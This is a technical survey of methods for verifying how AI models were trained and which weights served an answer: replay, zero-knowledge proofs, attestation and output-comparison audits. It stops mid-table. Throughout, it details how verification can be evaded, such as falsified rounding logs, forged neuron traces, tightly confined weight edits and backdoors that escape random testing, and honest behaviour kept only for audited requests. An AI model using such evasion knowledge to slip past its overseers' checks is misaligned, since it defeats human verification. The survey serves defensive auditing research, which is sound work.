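In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe how a verifier with the checkpoints can test whether the model trained on a particular example at the claimed time. The test works because models temporarily overfit, doing unusually well on examples they have just seen.

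Choi and colleagues also have the developer commit to a random seed in a way that the verifier can check. The seed is a number that determines the random choices made during training. Their methods detected every attack on proof of learning known at the time.

The test is fairly fast, but the verifier has to assume that temporary overfitting occurs, which Srivastava and colleagues warn may not always be true. A model that shows every sign of having seen the declared data can also have trained on other data. Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own method in *Training Witnesses* and found that the test could not reliably detect added data.

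### Replaying a run exactly

Srivastava and colleagues avoid the need for a tolerance by making different chips produce identical weights. The developer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. This usually removes the differences between chips, which begin in the last few digits. It fails when two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Rounded to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3.

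To prevent this, the developer logs which way it rounded each result near a boundary, and the auditor rounds those results the same way. The auditor rounds other results as usual, because copying every choice would cause new errors. For example, if the developer rounded 2.0001 down to 2, an auditor whose chip gave 1.9999 would round down to 1.

With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights when training an image classifier and when fine-tuning GPT-2. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, while saving the weights took 2.78 gigabytes. The auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices in each step. A dishonest developer could falsify choices only for results near a boundary, and could not use them to pass off different training data. Srivastava and colleagues say researchers still need to study what such a developer could achieve.

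Exact replay also lets a judge settle disputes with little computation. The developer and the auditor each build a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the tree, halving the range each time, until they find two consecutive checkpoints where they agree on the first and disagree on the second. For 10,000 checkpoints, this takes about 14 comparisons. The judge then reruns only the training between those two checkpoints to see who is right. A developer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

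*Verde* (2025) applies this idea when a client pays two or more companies to train the same model. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step where the results diverged and then narrows the dispute to a smaller part of the calculation. The client is guaranteed the correct result if at least one company is honest. If all of them return the same wrong result, the client does not find out. The client also pays for the training at least twice, and the companies need software that gives identical results on different hardware.

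### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

An auditor who replays a run sees the weights and the data, which the developer may want to keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can commit to both and prove that they satisfy the equations of the training algorithm. In the two-weight model, the equation for one step is

w′ = w − η(w·x − y)x,

where w is the old weights, w′ the new ones, x the input, y the desired output and η the learning rate. The verifier sees only commitments to these values and learns that the equation holds. The commitment to w′ becomes the starting point for the next step, so the proofs link the first weights to the last.

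*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to logistic regression. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) extended it to a neural network with 10 million weights. In its system, Kaizen, each new proof also confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the final proof covers the whole run. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many training steps it covers.

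The developer has to generate the proof, which is slow. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 examples. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 153 days.

Low-rank fine-tuning is easier to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved single low-rank steps for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. For the slowest model, proving one step on one example took 249 seconds and producing the commitments took another 554 seconds, so 1,000 steps would take about nine days. Verification took less than four seconds per step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list a newer system, VFT, that proves a low-rank step in 17 to 31 seconds and combines the proofs into one certificate, but they don't give the model size.

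These systems replace the rounded arithmetic of AI chips with exact arithmetic on whole numbers. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that the proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips normally perform. For the proof to apply, the developer would have to release the weights that the whole-number calculation produced.

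Another way to reduce the computation is to prove something about the final weights instead of the training steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving that the weights are close to the best possible ones for the committed data. This is most informative when only one best solution exists, but a neural network usually has many.

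*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to the weights before an auditor chooses test texts, and then prove how well the model scores on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations in the prototype took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model had trained. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", but the method does not show which data or program produced the weights. A tampered model that scored equally well would also pass.

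### The largest runs checked so far

Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses handles ordinary training from scratch on larger models than the other complete methods described here. After each update, their software multiplies the weight matrices by fixed, narrower matrices and hashes the results. It also records hashes of the data and of the training algorithm's internal state. Each record depends on the one before, so nobody can remove or alter one without breaking the chain. During training, a program on the developer's machines repeats about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random. Anyone can then check the resulting certificate with little computation.

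In tests, the method almost always caught inserted data in the amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. But a single false update would have about a 99 per cent chance of not being replayed.

The method also relies on a sealed program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate it, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the machine. A zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but would be slower.

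| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning (Jia and colleagues) | about 23 million weights | storing checkpoints and rerunning selected segments | that nobody has exploited the tolerance |
| Exact replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.2–1.4 times the training time, plus 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor | at least one honest auditor |
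| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | the cryptography |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion, low-rank updates only | up to 13 minutes per step on one example | the cryptography |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | up to 1.19 times the training time | the sealed program |

Liu and Sharma measured the extra time over 100 million tokens of training, far fewer than a developer would normally use for a model with 2 billion weights. The figure should hold for longer runs because the work per update stays the same, but the certificate would grow.

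Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for much larger models. Their example is Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. The developer would commit to the program, data and starting weights, and then to intermediate results during training. Devices on the cables between machines would record hashes of the traffic, which would make it harder to fake a training run. An auditor would later choose some steps, and the developer would repeat them and prove that a random sample of the numbers was correct, using the chips' actual arithmetic. If 1 per cent of the numbers were wrong, a check of 4,605 of them would miss the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, by the same formula as before.

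The proposal estimates that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built such a system, and the paper lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest, according to the paper, is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight, for a model with at least a million weights. The paper states that nobody has demonstrated one, which overlooks Kaizen. However, Kaizen does not use the chips' own rounded arithmetic, which this proposal requires, so the risk remains.

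*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a less ambitious approach to secrecy, in which auditors would rerun random samples of the committed work on computers with no outside connection. They would use zero-knowledge proofs only if the technology matures. Both sides would have to trust that the isolated computers were secure.

### Good data and good code

Even a perfect proof shows only that the agreed program and data produced the weights. A model fine-tuned on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code would still be misaligned, even with a valid proof of its training. The program could also contain a mistake that everyone overlooked.

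If the training data is secret, the verifier knows that the developer used the data it committed to, but not what that data contains. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data, and auditors can later ask for proofs about the weights or the data. For example, an auditor could check whether the data includes a particular book. Checking whether any of the examples would teach the model to behave badly is much harder, because nobody knows how to write that question as a calculation.

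A developer could also train many models honestly and release the one whose behaviour it preferred, with a valid proof of how that model was trained. Committing to a random seed in advance prevents the developer from choosing among seeds within a declared run. To detect discarded runs, the verifier would need a record of every run the developer started.

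## Can a cryptographic proof show which weights produced an answer?

A provider can prove that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. In 2024 this took more than 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. By late 2026 the fastest systems could do it in a few minutes for models with 30 billion weights or more, using roughly 40 to 95 times the computing resources needed to produce the answer. The proof ties the answer to a commitment the provider published earlier, so it identifies the developer's model only if the customer knows the commitment belongs to that model.

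### What a remote customer cannot see

The customer of a remote service has no weight file to hash. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) warns that a provider may save money by running a smaller model than it advertises. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service may secretly pass requests to a different model, or an attacker may alter the answer on its way to the customer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a provider could also store the weights less precisely than promised or cut answers short.

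Auditors face a similar problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model but uses a biased one for its customers.

### From prompt to proof

A typical system for proving a model's answers works in four steps:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a commitment to the converted weights.
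2. The customer sends a prompt, and the provider runs the converted model on it.
3. The provider produces a proof that the committed weights, the prompt and the answer satisfy the model's equations.
4. The customer checks the proof against the published commitment.

The conversion is necessary because rounding on AI chips can vary from run to run. Fixed-point arithmetic avoids this by storing every number as a whole multiple of a small unit. If the unit is 1/256, the system stores 0.5 as 128 and 1.7 as 435. Their product is 55,680, and dividing by 256² gives 0.8496, close to the true value of 0.85. Every rounding follows fixed rules, so all computers get the same result.

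Proof systems also keep only each number's remainder after dividing by a large prime, p, so a wrong result that differs from the right one by exactly p would look correct. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of the numbers in each step to prevent this.

### Checking a matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that their product, C, has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Freivalds' test checks this without recomputing C. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks that A(Br) = Cr. With r = (3, 5), the calculation is:

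- Br = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)
- A(Br) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)
- Cr = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 50×5) = (167, 379)

If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 384 and the test would have failed. The test saves no work on matrices this small, but for two 4,000-by-4,000 matrices, the usual method takes 64 billion multiplications and the test takes 48 million.

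A false product can pass the check only by chance. Suppose one entry of C is wrong. For any choice of the other components of r, at most one value of the component that multiplies this entry makes the errors in its row cancel out. If the verifier chooses each component at random from p possible values, the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in p, or about 1 in 2 billion with Sable's prime.

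The verifier must choose r after the provider has fixed C. A provider who knew that r would be (3, 5) could change the second row of C to (48, 47), which also gives 379. Many proof systems prevent this by calculating the random numbers from a hash of everything the provider has already committed to.

### Checking weights that stay hidden

Freivalds' test requires the verifier to read all three matrices, but the customer cannot see the weights. Many systems therefore use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a few numbers.

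The model with two weights shows how it works. Suppose the provider has committed to the weights (2, 3) and claims that the output on (1, 2) is 8. Both sides treat the weights as points on a straight line, w(t) = 2 + t, so that w(0) = 2 and w(1) = 3. They treat the input in the same way, as x(t) = 1 + t. The check then takes three steps:

- The provider sends the polynomial g(t) = w(t)x(t) = 2 + 3t + t². The customer confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 6 = 8.
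- The customer picks a random t, say 10, and computes g(10) = 132 and x(10) = 11.
- The provider uses the commitment to prove that w(10) = 12. Since 12 × 11 = 132, the claim passes.

If the provider had secretly used the weights (1, 3), the output would have been 7 and the polynomial 1 + 3t + 2t². Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, as they should, but its value at 10 is 231. The committed weights give 132, so the customer rejects the answer. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two values of t, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/p.

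Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. In Sable, the provider starts from the answer and works back through the layers until the remaining claims are only about the prompt and the committed weights.

For steps that are not sums, such as the exponentials in attention, the system lists every permitted input and its output in a table, and the provider proves that each pair it used appears there. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), each table has 65,536 entries.

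The basic sumcheck protocol reveals a little about the weights. A customer who learns that w(10) = 12 can deduce that −9w1 + 10w2 = 12. If a second proof with t = 4 showed that −3w1 + 4w2 = 6, the customer could solve the two equations for both weights. Zero-knowledge systems mask such values with random numbers. Sable does not yet do this, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. For now, Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

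### What a proof costs

Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang introduced in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, proved a run of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on a server without a graphics chip, but the smallest version of GPT-2 has only 124 million weights.

NanoZK proves each layer separately. Each proof shows that the layer turns one committed internal state into another, and the customer checks that each layer starts from the state where the previous one ended. Different machines can therefore prove different layers at the same time. The proofs for 12 layers total about 83 kB, compared with 101 to 126 kB for earlier systems.

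NanoZK's speed at realistic sizes is still a projection. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128, where one layer took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPT-2's layers have a width of 768, and the projected time for GPT-2 is about 14 minutes on one graphics chip or two minutes on 12. An auditor could save time by checking only the layers where changes have the most effect, but would miss a fact edited in an unchecked layer.

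The table shows systems that proved larger models. The rates are for one graphics chip.

| System | Model | Chip | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | A100 | 2.6 | under 200 kB | yes |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | H100 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | yes |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | H100 | 111 | 18.8 MB | yes |
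| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB | no |

Newer chips account for part of the improvement since zkLLM. Attestable reported its own figures and, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, describes them as alpha results. The figures are plausible, because Sable reached a similar speed on a model of similar size.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source software, produced proofs for by far the largest model, Llama 4 Maverick. The model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces the work. FlashProve reaches 111 tokens per second by proving 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes 70 to 95 times the resources of ordinary use.

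Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, describes what FlashProve's proofs leave out. By default, a proof checks only one token, the model's most probable choice after the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve does not check random choices between tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short passes as complete. Sable proves every generated token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops.

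Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer. At public prices for graphics chips, that costs about 6.4 cents. A customer can check the proof in about 19 seconds on one processor core. Because of its size, the proof is more practical for an occasional audit than for every reply.

Short prompts take more proving time per token than longer ones. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that, for two versions of GPT-2, proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4. One likely reason is that the work involving the commitment to the weights depends little on the prompt's length, as Xia and colleagues found for fine-tuning proofs. With long texts, attention takes most of the proving time because it compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, slightly more than four times as long as for 4,096.

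The systems also differ in how long their security is likely to last. zkLLM and NanoZK use elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge their proofs. Sable and FlashProve rely on hashes and error-correcting codes, which nobody knows how to break with a quantum computer.

### The converted model is a changed model

The proof applies to a version of the model converted to whole numbers, and the conversion changes the model's behaviour. In Solberg's tests, Qwen2.5-32B and its converted copy agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3 per cent of positions, a flip rate of 13.7 per cent by Felicio's measure. FlashProve's conversion had a flip rate of 6.8 per cent on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another.

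Average scores changed much less. Two converted Qwen3 models lost at most 1.6 points on MMLU and 1.7 points on school mathematics. But one of them, Qwen3-32B, began 527 of 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. The conversion therefore has side effects, and a developer who has tested only the original model should test the converted one too.

Song (2026) tries to avoid the conversion in *FlashProve-Next* by proving answers from a provider's ordinary software, with its usual rounding. The system took 450 seconds to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. Song has not yet finished the mathematical argument that this version of the proof reveals nothing secret.

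### Following a random path

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the cost by checking only a small sample of the calculation. The provider runs the model and commits to the output of every neuron, using a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks one output neuron at random, and the provider reveals:

- the neuron's output
- the outputs of all the neurons that feed into it
- the weights on those connections, which the provider must show match the published commitment

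The verifier recalculates the neuron's output from these numbers. It then picks one of the neurons that fed into that one and repeats the check, working back layer by layer to the prompt.

In the two-weight model, suppose the provider uses the weights (1, 3) instead of the committed weights (2, 3). On the input (1, 1), the provider reports 4, but the committed weights give 5, so the check fails.

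Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking unconnected neurons, but found that differences between models usually appear only in the later layers, so a random neuron in an early layer would often pass the check even if the provider had used a different model. A path of connected neurons always includes the later layers, and it ends at the customer's own prompt, which the provider cannot falsify.

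This test works only if models that give different answers also differ at many points inside, a property called trace separation. Anchuri and colleagues checked for this property in two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. They trained one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels, then compared them on 3,522 pictures of dogs. They also compared versions of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The internal differences were clear on every path they tested.

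They then tried to forge the internal values, for example by working backwards from a false answer or gradually adjusting them until they fitted. No forgery went undetected in millions of paths, although a cleverer attack might succeed.

The provider only has to hash values it has already calculated and reveal a few of them, so proving time fell from minutes to milliseconds. The proofs are moderately larger than those of full cryptographic systems.

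In exchange, the method gives a weaker guarantee, called other-model soundness. It limits a provider's chance of passing after running a different model and getting a substantially different output. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of model and prompt for which trace separation holds. The two image classifiers had learned different tasks, so they provide little evidence about a lightly edited copy.

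A small, targeted edit can fall outside the guarantee. On most prompts the edited model gives the same answer as the original, so there is no substantial difference to detect. The test may miss the change even on the prompt that the edit targets. If an attacker alters only the weights leading into one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching that neuron. The verifier would need about 12,000 paths for a 95 per cent chance of catching the edit.

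A provider can also exploit this weakness by inventing an answer and falsifying the internal values to match. Anchuri and colleagues leave how to prevent this in language models as an open problem. They suggest using the method where customers make many requests or where a provider caught cheating would face a heavy penalty.

The basic method also exposes parts of the model. Checking one neuron with 4,096 inputs reveals 4,096 weights and 4,096 internal values, so repeated audits could reveal much of a secret model. Anchuri and colleagues discuss preventing this with zero-knowledge proofs, which would make the method slower.

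### Whose weights did the provider commit to?

A valid proof shows that the provider has weights that match the published commitment and that the model with those weights turns the prompt into the answer. It doesn't show that the weights are the ones the developer trained. If an intruder changes the weights from (2, 3) to (1, 3) before the provider commits to them, the provider can still give a valid proof that the output on (1, 1) is 4. Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone computes the commitment correctly when training ends, and NanoZK's customer must compare the commitment with the one announced for the model.

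For an open model, customers can calculate the commitment themselves. A fixed program converts the published weights to whole numbers, and Solberg's commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, so anyone with the original file can repeat the conversion and calculate the root. If the file also has a valid signature from the developer, the customer has a complete chain of evidence from the developer to the answer.

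If the weights are secret, a customer cannot tell whether the commitment matches the files the developer signed. The developer therefore has to sign the commitment too, as with any converted copy. A provider who fine-tunes the model needs a new commitment and another proof showing how it relates to the developer's.

Some commitments can also be used only a limited number of times. FlashProve's commitment works for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million passages at 24 per batch. After that, the developer must sign a new one, and customers need to check that it covers the same weights.

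When the developer runs the service itself, its signature lets customers check that they are all getting the same model and that it has not changed since the previous week, but not that it is the model the developer described in public. Customers must all see the same commitment to make these checks, so the developer should post it in a public log. An auditor who tests the model behind that commitment can then rule out fairwashing for any answer that comes with a valid proof.

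A provider might still use the right weights only for answers it expects to have to prove. Customers can prevent this by requesting proofs at random after they receive the answers. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computation as producing it, proving one answer in 100 adds half to the provider's total computation. A provider that used another model for a tenth of its answers would then have a 95 per cent chance of being caught within about 3,000 answers.

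Even with the right weights, a provider can change an answer by adding hidden instructions to the prompt, so the proof has to cover the complete input, including any text the customer cannot see. A cryptographic commitment to that text can keep it secret while letting customers check that it stays the same from one request to the next.

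## What can trusted hardware and output tests reveal about a remote model?

Trusted hardware can show a customer which software and weights a remote machine has loaded. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. Tests that compare a service's answers with those of a reference model need no special hardware and often no help from the provider. They have exposed many services that behave differently from the published model, but they can easily miss a small edit that leaves most answers unchanged.

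### Attestation

A customer gains little by asking a provider for the hash of its weights. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, point out that a dishonest provider can give customers correct information about the original model while running a different one. With attestation, a chip produces the report instead, usually as follows:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running measurement. The new measurement is the hash of the old one followed by the hash of the new piece, so software that loads later cannot erase an earlier entry.
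2. The program that loads the model hashes the weights and adds that hash to the record.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs the number and the measurement with a secret key that its maker has certified. The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature with the maker's public key and compares the measurement with a reference hash, which the developer should have signed.

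The report should also contain a public encryption key whose matching private key exists only inside the measured machine. If customers encrypt their prompts with this public key, the provider cannot show them a report from one machine and answer the prompts on another.

Nvidia has supported attestation on its AI chips since the H100, and cloud companies rent out machines with this feature. Most of the slowdown from using it comes from encrypting data as it passes between the main processor and the AI chip. Large language models do a lot of calculation for each byte they move this way, so they typically lose only a few per cent of their speed. Apple uses attestation on its own chips in Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of its AI features. It records measurements of the server software in a public log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose software appears there.

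The customer has to trust that the chip's maker protects its keys and that the firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, measures everything correctly. In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could attach cheap equipment to its memory to extract secrets and forge attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. This is a serious gap when the provider is the suspect, because the provider has physical access to the server.

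### Comparing samples of answers

Customers whose provider offers no attestation can still study its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of text from a service with samples from the published weights. Suppose the published model answers "yes" to a question 90 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time. The probability that two answers match is:

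- 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for two from the published model
- 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for two from the service
- 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for one of each

The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.18. Two identical models would give 0, apart from random variation. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference this large. For longer answers, the test counts the positions at which two texts agree.

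In trials with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across changes such as compression, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints, each a model offered by one company, in the summer of 2024. All were supposed to run one of four Llama models, but 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights. Some differed from the published model as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited, and all its endpoints passed. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

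A model can fail an output test even if nobody has changed its weights. *AgentProv* (2026) reports an audit of nine endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Five of them charged for more input tokens than the auditors had sent, a sign that the provider was adding hidden instructions. Model equality testing rejected all five, but the hidden instructions alone could have caused this.

### Newer audits

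Later tests are cheaper. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own favourite answers. For a typical prompt, a model gave its most common answer 71 per cent of the time. The survey cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers offering the same model. In ten pairs, the two providers' answers differed as much as those of different models. One endpoint sold as a company's own flagship model was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. These findings justify investigation but don't prove anything on their own. The full test wrongly rejected 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 per cent of impostors, at a threshold chosen to make the two error rates equal.

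*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) presents a similar test for companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test uses five prompts and 250 requests, and had high detection rates when one of 16 models completely replaced another. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures a service's average departure from the reference and its worst runs on long answers. The worst runs matter because one bad stretch can spoil the result of a long task.

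*From Models to Services*, a 2026 survey, cites earlier findings that tests of this kind need many queries, and that rounding differences distort tests that use a model's probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduce both problems by averaging. They repeatedly send the single letter "x", record the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and compare the averages from two periods. This detected a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

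Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They could not confirm the causes. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply. The method works only if a service reveals its probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach did so.

### Recomputing an answer with a shared seed

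An auditor who has the weights can check individual answers instead of comparing samples. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a rerun normally produces different text, but an auditor who knows the random seed can reproduce the choices.

*DiFR* presents a test based on a common way of choosing tokens, in which software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. Suppose the scores for "red" and "blue" are 2.0 and 1.8, and the random seed gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so the model should choose "blue". If the provider's answer has "red" instead, the auditor records the gap of 0.4 between the totals.

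Rounding differences between chips rarely change which token is chosen unless two totals are almost equal. If the totals were 2.6999 and 2.7000, an honest provider might return the wrong token, but the gap would be only 0.0001. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens, limiting the effect of very large ones, and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on various chips. Rerunning takes less computing time than generating the answer because the auditor already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

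The test needed no more than 300 tokens to detect a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. At that length, for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, a compressed sample had a larger average gap than an honest one more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Nearly perfect detection with at most 1 per cent false alarms took about 1,000 tokens. Smaller changes took longer to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the model's record of earlier tokens was stored in 8 bits. In the same Qwen3 model, the basic test could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest runs came from different kinds of chip.

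Small changes take so many tokens to find because a token that matches the correct model's has a gap of zero and gives no direct evidence of a change. With minor faults, more than 95 per cent of tokens often matched.

The provider can supply more evidence by sending a few numbers calculated from the model's internal state at each token. A different model produces slightly different numbers even when its tokens match, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. A provider could fake the numbers only by running the correct model too, which would cancel any savings. But it could write any text and run the correct model on it to get matching numbers, so this check does not show that the model generated the text.

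Few services let customers set the seed in a way that an auditor can reproduce, but auditors don't need a seed if they ask the service to always choose the most probable token. In November 2025, DiFR used this method to test five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the published model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit compression it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this test by running the correct model only for requests that turn randomness off.

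### Inputs that react to small changes

Auditors can also make a change easier to see by choosing inputs whose outputs depend strongly on the weights. If someone raises the first weight of the two-weight model from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by 0.1 on (1, 0) and by 1 on (10, 0), but stays the same on (0, 1).

He and colleagues call such inputs sensitive samples. They start with an ordinary picture and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase

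S = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

where f is the model's output, W the weights and x the picture. S measures how much small changes in the weights would move the output. The picture has to stay close to the original so that the provider cannot recognise it as a test. One picture may not be enough, because a neuron that outputs zero hides any small change to its outgoing weights. The researchers therefore select several pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible.

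In one experiment, researchers altered a traffic-sign classifier so that it misread stop signs but still recognised other signs. Testing with two ordinary pictures detected the change 10.6 per cent of the time, while testing with two sensitive samples always detected it. In a face-recognition model with a backdoor, two sensitive samples detected the change 99.8 per cent of the time, even though the customer saw only the name the model ranked first. Both models were image classifiers that always gave the same answer for the same picture. The attackers did not try to preserve the models' outputs on the test pictures, as they might have done if they had known the pictures.

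*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two possible next tokens are almost tied. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses between tokens. At temperature T, the probability of each token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an edit raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which would take a huge number of requests to notice. At 0.001, it rises to 99.995 per cent, so the other token almost never appears.

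Finding border inputs does not require the weights. The researchers sent short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt on 78 per cent of 131 endpoints. With five border inputs and three requests for each, the test gave a higher score to a model after one step of fine-tuning than to an unchanged copy 87 per cent of the time.

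Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had begun sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

### Why a well-confined edit is hard to find

If an edit changes a share p of answers, the chance that n random queries all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, as with spot checks of a training run. For an edit that affects one query in a million, 10,000 random queries have about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. The auditor would need about three million queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a changed answer, and would then have to recognise it as changed.

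Confining an edit well makes p small, which is what users want from a repair. It also helps an attacker, because an edit that preserves more of the model's other behaviour is harder to find by random testing.

Most edits leave traces elsewhere. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples, 42 training steps were enough for them to detect the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A ROME edit slightly changes a layer's output for most inputs, even when the final answer stays the same. Fingerprints and recomputation can do better than random testing because they detect small numerical differences like these.

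Their advantage shrinks as the edit gets smaller. Chauvin and colleagues found low-rank fine-tuning much harder to detect than ordinary fine-tuning. In one small model, a single low-rank step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. Once an edit's effect on the test prompts is smaller than the rounding noise, an auditor has to average over more requests. Halving the noise takes about four times as many requests.

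None of these output tests can detect an edit that has exactly no effect on the model's outputs for the test prompts, such as a table of replacement answers for a few other questions. Attestation would still reveal the table if the measurement covered it, and a zero-knowledge proof of the answer would fail if the table had replaced the model's output. Random path sampling, however, could miss a small change to the weights.

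The table compares the methods. The researchers tested them on different models, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
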